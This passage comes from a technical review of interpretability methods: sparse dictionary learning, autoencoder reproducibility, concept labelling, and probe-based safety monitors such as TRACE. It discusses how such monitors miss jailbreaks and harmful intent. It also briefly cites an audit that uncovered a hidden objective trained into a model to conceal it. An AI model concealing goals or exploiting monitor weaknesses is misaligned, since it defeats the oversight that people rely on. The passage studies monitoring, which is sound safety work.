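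The labels are less reliable as descriptions of concepts. An activation normally contains several concepts, and ITDA stores their sum as one atom. Suppose a layer has one neuron each for "red", "apple" and "car", and the dictionary holds two stored activations, from a red apple and a red car. After rescaling, the atoms are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). An input about an apple of no particular colour has the activation (0, 1, 0). Matching pursuit first assigns 0.71 to the red-apple atom, which introduces red that the input lacks. To cancel part of this red, the second step assigns −0.35 to the red-car atom, although neither the input nor the red-apple atom involves cars.

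Real decompositions look similar. One test input for the 70-billion-parameter model was a patent for a camera system, cut off at the phrase "obtaining information". The atom with the largest coefficient, 4.2, came from another patent, about electronic imaging of financial documents. An atom from a sentence about gathering information on the pain of childbirth had a coefficient of 2.0. Presumably the first atom reflects the style or subject of patents and the second reflects the word "information", but the labels do not show which part of each text matters.

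Leask and colleagues give one example where the label is informative and one where it is misleading. An atom stored at the word "surprising" responds most strongly to expressions of surprise, such as "It astounds me". Another, stored at the word "a", responds to offers of help, particularly with homework. Its prompt was an advertisement for homework help, but the label alone doesn't show whether the atom represents the word or its context.

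## Whether learned concepts are reproducible and correctly labelled

Unlike a word list, a learned dictionary might contain different atoms if it were trained again, and the names people later give its atoms might not fit them. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can indeed learn substantially different dictionaries if their random starting points differ. An atom for gasoline that appears in one run but not in the next may therefore be a product of the training run rather than of the network being studied.

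### Measuring agreement between runs

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure the agreement between two dictionaries of equal size in two ways. They match the atoms one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. The agreement in directions is the average cosine of the pairs. To get the agreement in coefficients, they compute the correlation between the two atoms' coefficients over many inputs for each pair, then average these correlations.

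Two training runs can learn the same direction but assign it different coefficients on the same input. For example, if both runs learn a gasoline atom but only one also learns a diesel atom, the other run's gasoline atom will be active on inputs about diesel.

Duplicate atoms can inflate how well two runs' directions appear to agree. If both runs find the same 100 directions and store each one ten times, they match perfectly, even though 900 of each run's 1,000 atoms are redundant. Choi and colleagues therefore count two kinds of wasted atoms. Dead atoms are active on fewer than one input in a million. Duplicates belong to a group in which every pair has a cosine similarity above a threshold, and their count is averaged over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

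### Replacing the encoder during training

Choi and colleagues suspect that training runs learn different dictionaries because each dictionary update relies on inaccurate coefficients from the encoder. They tested part of this idea on synthetic activations with a known dictionary. For a ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 atoms, replacing the encoder's coefficients with a solver's after training raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 atoms, training had found a poor dictionary, and the solver raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17.

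Their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), therefore uses a solver from the start. Each training step has four parts:

1. Solve the lasso with nonnegative coefficients for every activation in the batch, using the current dictionary.
2. Refit the coefficients of the selected atoms without the penalty, keeping them nonnegative.
3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same input. If their cosine s exceeds a margin μ, add a penalty that grows with s, in its simplest form (s − μ)².
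4. Hold the coefficients fixed, change the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error plus the similarity penalty, and rescale them to length 1.

The similarity penalty ignores atoms that are never active together, so the atoms for two dog breeds can stay close if no picture shows both. Choi and colleagues tested refitting and the penalty separately on CLIP and on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 12,288 atoms of which about 128 were active:

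| Version | CLIP, agreement in directions | CLIP, duplicates | Pythia, agreement in directions | Pythia, duplicates | Pythia, dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On Pythia, refitting makes the difference between failure and success. Without it, training needed twice the sparsity penalty to reach a similar number of active atoms, and four fifths of the dictionary died. (None of the CLIP versions had dead atoms.)

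The similarity penalty removes duplicate atoms but lowers agreement. Most of that drop occurs because the duplicates had inflated the score. When Choi and colleagues removed atoms with cosine similarities above 0.6 from the CLIP dictionary trained with refitting alone, its agreement also fell to 0.78.

### Comparison with six autoencoders

The comparison includes four variants besides ReLU and TopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms but lets the number vary between inputs. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and MP-SAE computes its coefficients by matching pursuit. iSAE, which also aims at consistency, penalises dictionaries in which different sparse coefficients give nearly the same reconstruction. The table shows averages over three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, some of them computed from the separate results for each setting.

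| Method | CLIP, directions | CLIP, coefficients | CLIP, share of atoms neither dead nor duplicate | Pythia, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| MP-SAE | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| iSAE | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

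On CLIP, ConSDL is clearly ahead in agreement between coefficients, which matters most to anyone who reads them. On Pythia, it barely beats the plain ReLU autoencoder, and its agreement in directions, 0.85, is slightly below that of the best competing method. How the settings were chosen also slightly favours ConSDL. For ConSDL and ReLU, Choi and colleagues picked the sparsity penalty that gave the best combination of agreement and usable atoms within a target range, whereas the TopK variants had to use the target itself.

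An average cosine of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, more than twice the error that produced a false reading for "apple" in an earlier example. But individual atoms vary widely. In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 of the 12,288 ConSDL atoms had a cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU. A user could keep only the atoms above that threshold.

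With 12,288 atoms on Pythia, ConSDL takes 8.2 microseconds per token to compute coefficients, compared with 0.14 for a ReLU encoder, and takes about eleven times as long to train. Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

### Why training can settle on a wrong dictionary

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, with nonnegative amounts and with each concept absent from most inputs. They show that even under this idealised assumption, an autoencoder with more atoms than there are concepts can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true directions.

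The two-neuron layer with "red" at (1, 0) and "apple" at (0, 1) shows how. A wrong dictionary has three atoms:

- (0.71, 0.71), the sum of red and apple
- (0.71, −0.71), red minus apple
- (−0.71, 0.71), apple minus red

Suppose a ReLU encoder uses these atoms as its weights. For red alone, the coefficients are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the weighted sum of the atoms is exactly (1, 0). The same encoder also reproduces every other mixture of red and apple exactly, so reconstruction error can't be used to identify the true dictionary.

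The choice between the two dictionaries depends on sparsity, which can lead to the wrong one. If both concepts always have strength 1, the true dictionary's coefficients add up to 1 when one concept is present and to 2 when both are. The wrong dictionary's coefficients add up to 1.41 in either case. If more than 41 per cent of the inputs with at least one of the concepts have both, the absolute-value penalty is lower on average for the wrong dictionary.

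The true dictionary is therefore identifiable only if both the data and the atoms meet certain conditions. Only a few concepts can be active at once, their directions must be distinct enough, and they must occur separately often enough that no other dictionary gives a sparser code. Even then, the algorithm has to find the dictionary. According to the theory that Choi and colleagues summarise, alternating minimisation recovers both the dictionary and the coefficients if it has enough activations and starts close to the truth, but nobody can check how close it starts on a real network.

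Training can also get stuck with a dead atom, one that never activates. In an example by Tang and colleagues, an autoencoder has two atoms but can use only one per input. The first atom has encoder weights (1, 1), so it responds equally to red and to apple. Its decoder vector is (0.5, 0.5), and the second atom is dead. The squared error is then 0.5 for an input containing either concept alone. As long as the first atom responds to both concepts, no change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone reduces the total error, so the second atom stays dead.

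Tang and colleagues prove that such points, which they call spurious partial minima, exist for every grouping of concepts that an encoder can realise and that makes some atom respond to several concepts. Not all of them are traps, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still reduce the error. Tang and colleagues restarted the unused atoms of an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B during training and reached a lower final error, which they present as evidence that these minima matter in practice. The result fits the theory, but using more atoms would normally lower the error anyway.

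The proofs also replace the real error with one calculated for each concept in isolation. The two errors differ by at most n²(1 − S)² times the largest squared error on any input, where n is the number of concepts and S is the share of inputs from which each is absent. If an average of one concept is active per input, this bound equals the largest squared error and guarantees nothing. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, with 1,000 concepts and S = 0.99, about ten are active per input and the bound is a hundred times the largest squared error. The theory explains how training can go wrong when concepts rarely occur together, but training on real activations may also fail in other ways.

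### Agreement without truth

If a network has one complete true dictionary and a method reliably finds it, every run returns the same atoms. Persistent disagreement then means that some runs have failed. (When there are far more concepts than atoms, two runs may also find different subsets of the true directions, and both be right about the atoms they have.)

However, runs can agree and still be wrong. In the red-apple example, once the two concepts occur together often enough, the wrong dictionary has a lower penalty than the true one, so a better optimiser makes it more likely that every run agrees on the wrong atoms. ConSDL's similarity penalty can also make runs agree on wrong atoms, because if the network uses very similar directions for two concepts that occur together, the penalty pushes their atoms apart in every run.

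Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests look more encouraging. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and for coefficients the correlation was 0.99. ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in most settings, and in the hardest setting its atoms had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true ones. But the true atoms were random directions, and each concept occurred independently of the others, so the tests contained no pairs that usually appear together, like red and apple. Agreement between runs is most likely to be misleading for such pairs.

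Even on these data, there was an exception when the true dictionary had about 9,000 atoms and concept frequencies were very unequal. MP-SAE's runs matched each other with an average cosine of 0.61 but matched the true atoms with only 0.19, compared with roughly 0.15 expected by chance in a dictionary of that size. The coefficient agreement between runs was 0.05, so someone who did not know the true atoms could still have detected the failure.

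### Naming an atom afterwards

A reproducible atom still needs a label. Usually a language model reads the inputs on which the atom's coefficient is highest and writes a short description to serve as the label. To score the description, a model given only this text predicts where the atom will be active on other inputs, and the score reflects how often it is right. Choi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write the labels for their Pythia atoms. Some atoms had their highest coefficients on function words, so their labels had to come from the surrounding text.

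A name based on an atom's strongest activations may not fit its weak ones. Suppose an atom is active on 10,000 tokens. Its coefficient is above 5 on 500 of them, all about gasoline, and below 1 on the other 9,500, of which only 950 are about gasoline. A model that reads the top twenty examples will write "gasoline", and a test that compares strong activations with inactive tokens will give that description a perfect score. But the name fits only 14.5 per cent of the tokens on which the atom is active.

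The encoder causes some of these weak activations. As the example with three fuels showed, a single pass cannot separate every combination of overlapping atoms, so related concepts can produce small false coefficients. These would not set off an alarm with a threshold of 5, but they would affect SAFE-Dict's score, which adds up many coefficients. A fair test therefore samples from the whole range of coefficients. It also includes inputs where the coefficient is zero, because only those can reveal concepts that the atom misses.

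A high automatic interpretability score should also be compared with a baseline. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that even dictionaries of random directions can get scores similar to those of trained ones. The inputs that lie furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, so a language model can usually come up with a description of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one atom in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower atoms in a larger one. Choi and colleagues report a case from CLIP in which a ConSDL atom for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 atoms had six counterparts in a dictionary of 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The six atoms had cosine similarities of between 0.65 and 0.75 with the original. The larger dictionary was also allowed four times as many active atoms per input, which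 let it represent this detail.

Choi and colleagues present this splitting as the discovery of finer concepts, and it may well be. But it causes the same problem as "knife" and "blade" for an alarm on a single coefficient, because one large coefficient is now spread over several. The amount of splitting also depends on the method. Across four networks, 45 to 55 per cent of ConSDL's reproducible atoms in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12 to 37 per cent for ReLU. In the retriever example, the ReLU and TopK atoms hardly changed.

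Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when an atom for a general concept stops responding to a special case of that concept because another atom responds to it instead. Tang and colleagues give a constructed example in which an atom for dogs responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds but not to border collies, which have their own atom. They also cite reports that absorption is frequent in trained autoencoders.

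The sparsity penalty is lower when the atom for a specific concept also covers the general concept it belongs to. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and whatever is specific to border collies is (0, 1), so that a collie has the activation (1, 1). With one atom for each, the coefficients are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If the second atom turns to (0.71, 0.71), it can reproduce the collie's activation by itself with a coefficient of 1.41, and the "dog" coefficient for collies drops to zero. This does not make reconstruction worse, because every collie is a dog and the dictionary never has to reproduce the collie part without the dog part.

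In this example, absorption lowers the objective, so better training and an exact solver would both produce it in every run. Tang and colleagues instead trace absorption to partial minima, which better training might escape. Inspecting the inputs that strongly activate the "dog" atom would not reveal absorption, because every input that activates the atom does show a dog. In a monitor, an atom for flammable liquids could likewise stay at zero for gasoline.

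### Learned and human-chosen directions

Another way to check a learned dictionary is to compare it with directions that people have chosen. Rocchi and colleagues take these from a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. For each direction v, they solve a nonnegative lasso over the autoencoder's atoms to see how much of v lies in the dictionary's concept cone, the set of nonnegative combinations of its atoms. Coverage is the share of the directions' squared length that the fits reproduce.

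They also measure how well a linear map from the autoencoder's coefficients predicts the human-concept scores (R²). For the last measure, they assign every atom to the human concept with the most similar activations and compare the top 20 on each image. The F1 score summarises the overlap. As a check, they ran the same tests on autoencoders with random weights. These are the results for TopK autoencoders on ImageNet:

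| Image model | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random | F1, trained | F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The trained dictionaries do better on R² and F1, so their coefficients contain information about human concepts that the coefficients of random dictionaries lack. The linear map can combine thousands of atoms, so a high R² doesn't mean that single atoms match single concepts. On a bird dataset, random dictionaries reached an R² of 0.71 to 0.85.

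Coverage, by contrast, can be high even for random atoms, because they are scattered over all directions and nonnegative sums of them can approximate almost anything. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary matches human concepts. This undercuts Rocchi and colleagues' conclusion that ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders align best with human concepts, which rests largely on those autoencoders' higher coverage.

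Low coverage does not necessarily count against trained dictionaries either. The human-chosen directions are probes, the weights of linear classifiers. As with gasoline and diesel, a learned atom could exactly match the direction in which the network represents a concept and still not help to reproduce the probe. Rocchi and colleagues stress that the human concepts are only a partial reference and have their own biases.

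### Fixing the labels during training

Labels can also be chosen before the dictionary is learned. Tang and colleagues do this for part of the dictionary with a method called feature anchoring, which penalises certain atoms and their encoder weights for moving away from known directions. They anchored 30 ImageNet classes to the average CLIP embeddings of their images. With a TopK autoencoder, the average similarity between a class's mean embedding and the best-matching encoder direction rose from 0.52 to 0.85. Part of this rise may come from the anchors themselves, since similar classes have similar mean embeddings and one anchor can match several. On synthetic data, where the evaluation excluded the anchored concepts, the share of true directions recovered rose only from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent.

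Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the labelled concepts into the language model itself. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks.

The labels come from Atlas, a pipeline that extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a short name, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. A trained annotator then marks which concepts occur in each chunk of text. Atlas labelled more than a trillion tokens, and the language model learned to predict the concepts along with the text.

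A concept module sits between the transformer and the layer that scores possible output tokens. It divides the hidden state into known concepts, unknown concepts that cover what the labels miss, and a residual. Each token's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts. Suppose the score for "pan" is 2.6, of which 2.0 comes from "cooking", −0.5 from "sports", 0.8 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Removing "cooking" at this point lowers the score by exactly 2.0. No sparse regression is needed, and the network uses the concept's direction by construction.

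A model could match the concept labels and still rely mostly on the residual for its predictions. Madsen and colleagues report that with larger training runs, models relied more on concepts relative to the residual and also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately.

This design makes the names reproducible, because every training run uses the same list, but it only partly solves two of the earlier problems. The unknown concepts have no labels, so they raise the same doubts as the atoms of an autoencoder. A known concept can also contain more than its name suggests, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes information about gender. The variable's calculated contribution to a word would still be correct, but its name would describe it incompletely. The labels can also be wrong. If the annotator regularly marks kerosene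 as gasoline, the model learns a "gasoline" concept that includes kerosene.

The concept module, which accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters, appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over three orders of magnitude of compute, and they report a small penalty that stayed fixed as compute increased. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because those models also differ in their data and architecture. The larger practical obstacle is that the method requires training a new language model, so it can't be used to read an existing one.

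## Concept coefficients compared with simpler detectors

A monitor that only has to detect gasoline may not need a dictionary. Sparse regression computes every coefficient from the activation h, so a classifier that reads h directly has access to at least as much information about gasoline. Decomposition could still help in practice. If one atom already represents gasoline, a few labelled examples may be enough to find it, and a detector with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Researchers have tested this mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

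### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with supervised methods at two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE atoms. For the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions and worked the concept into its answers. The negative examples were Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions. The evaluation set also had hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For "Golden Gate Bridge", a hard negative might mention a dental bridge.

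The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, as PaCE's successor did for its atoms. In the two-fuel layer, suppose the positive examples are about gasoline and have the activation (1, 0), while half of the negatives are about diesel and have the activation (0.8, 0.6), and the other half have the activation (0, 0). The difference of means is then (0.6, −0.3), and its dot product is 0.6 with gasoline and 0.3 with diesel. Like the earlier probe, this method corrects for diesel only if its examples include diesel.

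Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For steering, they pushed the activations along each method's direction while Gemma wrote an answer. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

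| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, atom chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
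| SAE, atom chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The two SAE rows use the same autoencoders, so the difference between 0.695 and 0.917 comes from the choice of atom. In most cases the SAE apparently had an atom that detected the concept fairly well, but a different atom had the matching description. The relevant figure for a monitor that chooses atoms by their descriptions is 0.695.

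The principal-component rows test methods similar to those used by PaCE and the robot monitor SAFE-Dict. For the last row, Wu and colleagues subtracted the mean of the positive examples before taking the first component, which is one of two possible readings of SAFE-Dict's method. The paired-differences row resembles PaCE's method, except that Wu and colleagues paired examples at random, while PaCE always pairs the concept with a different one. Both directions detect concepts far less well than a difference of means computed from the same kind of data. Wu and colleagues tested each direction only by its dot product, so a joint regression might close some of this gap.

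Word counts do nearly as well as the best methods, which suggests that many of the 500 concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary. The AxBench results are therefore weak evidence about concepts like deception, which have no distinctive vocabulary. Concepts are also much rarer in real text than in a balanced test. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1 per cent of the examples were positive, the ranking of the methods hardly changed and the SAEs still did poorly.

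The steering scores show that a good detector can be poor at steering the model's behaviour. The linear probe is practically tied for first in detection but steers worse than an SAE atom. Similarly, in the two-fuel example, the probe for gasoline pointed well away from the gasoline direction, so adding it to an activation would mostly add something else.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

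With 144 clean examples per concept, a supervised method may simply not need the help of a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions under which it would. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and mainly studied Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probe works in three steps:

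1. Run the SAE encoder on the activation of each text's last token.
2. Keep the k atoms whose average coefficients differ most between the two classes, with k = 16 or 128.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k coefficients, with an absolute-value penalty.

The baselines, including logistic regression and a small neural network, take the activation directly as input. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then checked whether having SAE probes among the options improved test results. Comparing dozens of SAE probes with a few baselines on the test data would have favoured SAEs, because the best of many attempts is often just lucky.

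With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results at any setting. In a third test, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this makes validation data unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE had no advantage.

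SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single atom detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The atom's description, "mentions of living rooms", is accurate for English but would mislead anyone monitoring a multilingual model.

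Other descriptions were wrong from the start. For example, the atom that best recognised places in Italy (AUROC 0.989) was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

On CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE atom for ungrammatical text and logistic regression were about equally accurate across all sentences. A vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the dataset's labels, and on those sentences the atom matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. However, matching the vote there means contradicting the label, which gives an advantage to any detector that predicts the labels less well.

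Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first announced a positive result for SAE probes in a LessWrong post, then revised it after further tests. The choice of baseline also explains some earlier successes. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each atom's highest coefficient over the whole text instead of its coefficient on the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent after they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight.

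### Harmful intent

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task closer to the work of a safety monitor, which was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and some of the harmless ones contained harmful text that the user only wanted processed, for example by counting its words. The test prompts came from different sources and used kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training set.

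A linear probe on the activation was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single SAE atom could not fit the training set. About 20 atoms together fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction Dz instead of on h. This probe, too, was significantly worse on new prompts, so the residual contained some of the information that the successful probe used. They give two possible reasons for the SAE's failure. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, which the SAE correctly finds and the probe adds up. Or the model may have a direction for harmful intent that the SAE missed. In either case, an alarm on a single coefficient would not work. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower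 priority, partly because of these results.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues used the atoms in the sparse probes to spot accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed these differences before the final tests. The linear probe might otherwise have learned them.

### Replies in favour of dictionaries

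These tests used early versions of SAEs, so later designs might do better. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues see more promise in the Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption. A better design might therefore help on tasks where a general atom misses special cases, but not if the model has no direction for the concept.

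A second reply is that the labels put SAEs at a disadvantage in AxBench. The supervised methods learn from examples written by the same generator as the test, so they can pick up its patterns. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions favour single words over abstract ideas, and attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to this. Atoms chosen with labelled examples score 0.917, which supports this explanation. But choosing atoms this way gives up the main attraction of a ready-made dictionary, because anyone with labelled examples can compute a difference of means instead.

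The strongest argument for dictionaries is that a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. In the LessWrong discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one commenter concedes that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovering unknown features. They add that SAEs may faithfully capture the model's own concepts, which may not be the ones people want to monitor.

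Some evidence suggests that concept dictionaries can help with discovery. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE features to help uncover a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. The objective was built in deliberately, so the audit had a known answer. Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written texts after seeing that the most informative atoms responded to punctuation. The flaw was that the machine-written texts ended with a full stop more often. They also found it by looking at the tokens on which a logistic regression was most active, so the dictionary's advantage here was convenience.

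A learned dictionary may not be the only tool for discovery. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components that make a verb agree with its subject. They tested a set of components by setting all the others to their average values and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb form. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve this preference almost perfectly, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. The result concerns the causes of one behaviour, not detection, and someone still has to interpret the neurons.

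For monitoring, these findings suggest using a dictionary to discover what might go wrong, then collecting examples of it and training a probe.

### TRACE: one codebook entry per token

Garg and colleagues' system, TRACE, uses both a probe-like detector and a dictionary. At each token, it estimates the risk that a language model's response is harmful. It also matches the token's activation to the nearest of 800 vectors in a learned codebook and records the match for people to inspect later.

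A sparse code describes the activation of "red apple" as some amount of "red" plus some amount of "apple", whereas TRACE assigns the activation to exactly one codebook entry and records no amount. A sparse code with 800 atoms can describe 319,600 different pairs, but a codebook with 800 entries can distinguish only 800 cases, so "red apple" needs its own entry or shares one with something similar. However, the codebook has no coefficients to shrink, and "cherry" cannot replace a sum of "red" and "apple". A small change in the activation can still switch it from one entry to another.

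The training also differs from that of an SAE. A decoder learns to predict the activations four layers later from the sequence of entries, and an extra loss term favors different entries for harmful and safe responses. Garg and colleagues call an entry harmful if it occurs in harmful responses more often than expected from the average rate.

A small recurrent network then reads the activation and the features of its assigned entry, and outputs a hazard qₜ between 0 and 1 for each token. The running risk after t tokens is

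Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

and the alarm goes off when it exceeds 0.5. The risk can never fall. A constant hazard of 0.01 crosses the threshold after 69 tokens, so in a safe response of 1,000 tokens the average hazard must stay below about 0.0007. Long responses are therefore at greater risk of false alarms. On S-Eval, one of the two test sets, most of TRACE's false alarms were indeed in the longest fifth of the safe responses.

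The table compares TRACE with a difference of means and with Kelp, an earlier detector that also follows the activations during generation. Each cell gives the F1 score and, in brackets, the percentage of safe responses that set off the alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful responses caught and the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model and test set | Difference of means | Kelp | TRACE |
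|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.525 (25.5) | 0.803 (7.5) | 0.837 (4.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.820 (36.2) | 0.896 (10.9) | 0.935 (7.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.487 (23.2) | 0.693 (8.4) | 0.789 (3.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.886 (7.5) | 0.919 (12.2) | 0.961 (2.7) |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 0.486 (25.8) | 0.735 (6.7) | 0.734 (8.1) |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 0.819 (9.4) | 0.904 (7.8) | 0.918 (4.2) |

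Difference of means, the best detector in AxBench, comes last in every row. Whether a response is harmful depends on what many tokens mean together, but here the method uses only the highest score of any single token.

TRACE's lead over Kelp doesn't come from its concepts, however. Garg and colleagues trained versions of the detector for Qwen3-8B with different inputs:

| Input to the detector | F1, WildGuard | F1, S-Eval |
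|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Codebook entry only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.837 | 0.935 |

The version without concepts is as good as the full one, and it also beats Kelp. Garg and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and value the concepts for the record they leave. (Some of their results for Kelp also differ from those its developers published.)

A language model, Gemini, named the record's entries from sample texts, and Garg and colleagues kept a name only if at least two of three independent runs agreed on it. This gave names to 422 of the 796 entries that were common enough to examine. In the responses that TRACE correctly flagged, entries without an agreed name made up an average of 76 per cent of the record up to the alarm, and entries labelled harmful made up 6.0 per cent. In the false alarms these shares were 76 and 5.0 per cent, so a reviewer could hardly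 tell from them whether an alarm was genuine. The record is better at revealing misses. In harmful responses that TRACE overlooked, 8 per cent of the record had a benign label, compared with 1 per cent in those it caught.

### Random atoms and shuffled labels

A monitor can perform well even if its concepts are not the right ones, so it should be compared with one that uses random atoms. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) tested concept bottleneck models whose concept scores are the dot products of a CLIP image embedding with the embeddings of a set of phrases. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, two sets of 60 relevant concepts reached accuracies of 90.9 and 91.2 per cent, while 60 phrases picked at random from an English dictionary reached 89.2 per cent.

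The random phrases work because the classifier can learn any weights. If C is the matrix of phrase embeddings and W holds the learned weights, the class scores are WᵀCh. This is a linear classifier on h whose weight vectors are restricted to combinations of the 60 phrase embeddings. Sixty embeddings are enough to separate ten classes, whatever the phrases mean.

Wang and Paschke propose reporting the relative gain over random concepts, which is (91.2 − 89.2)/89.2, or about 2 per cent, for the better of the two sets. Their method arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point only a few concepts. Its accuracy is 91.6 per cent with relevant concepts and 76.5 per cent with random ones, a gain of 20 per cent. Accuracy with relevant concepts hardly changed, so the larger gain comes mainly from lower accuracy with random ones. The gain applies to the set of concepts as a whole and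 doesn't validate individual labels. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the method activated "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture did not have.

Shuffling the labels tests something else, because it keeps the atoms the same and only swaps their names. It doesn't affect the accuracy of a classifier trained on the coefficients, since the classifier doesn't use the names. The control is informative only if the name determines a prediction in advance, for example that the "gasoline" coefficient will be high in scenes with gasoline. SAFE-Dict's retrieval test was of this kind. AxBench's SAE score of 0.695 comes from a similar test, in which the description alone determined which atom had to detect the concept.

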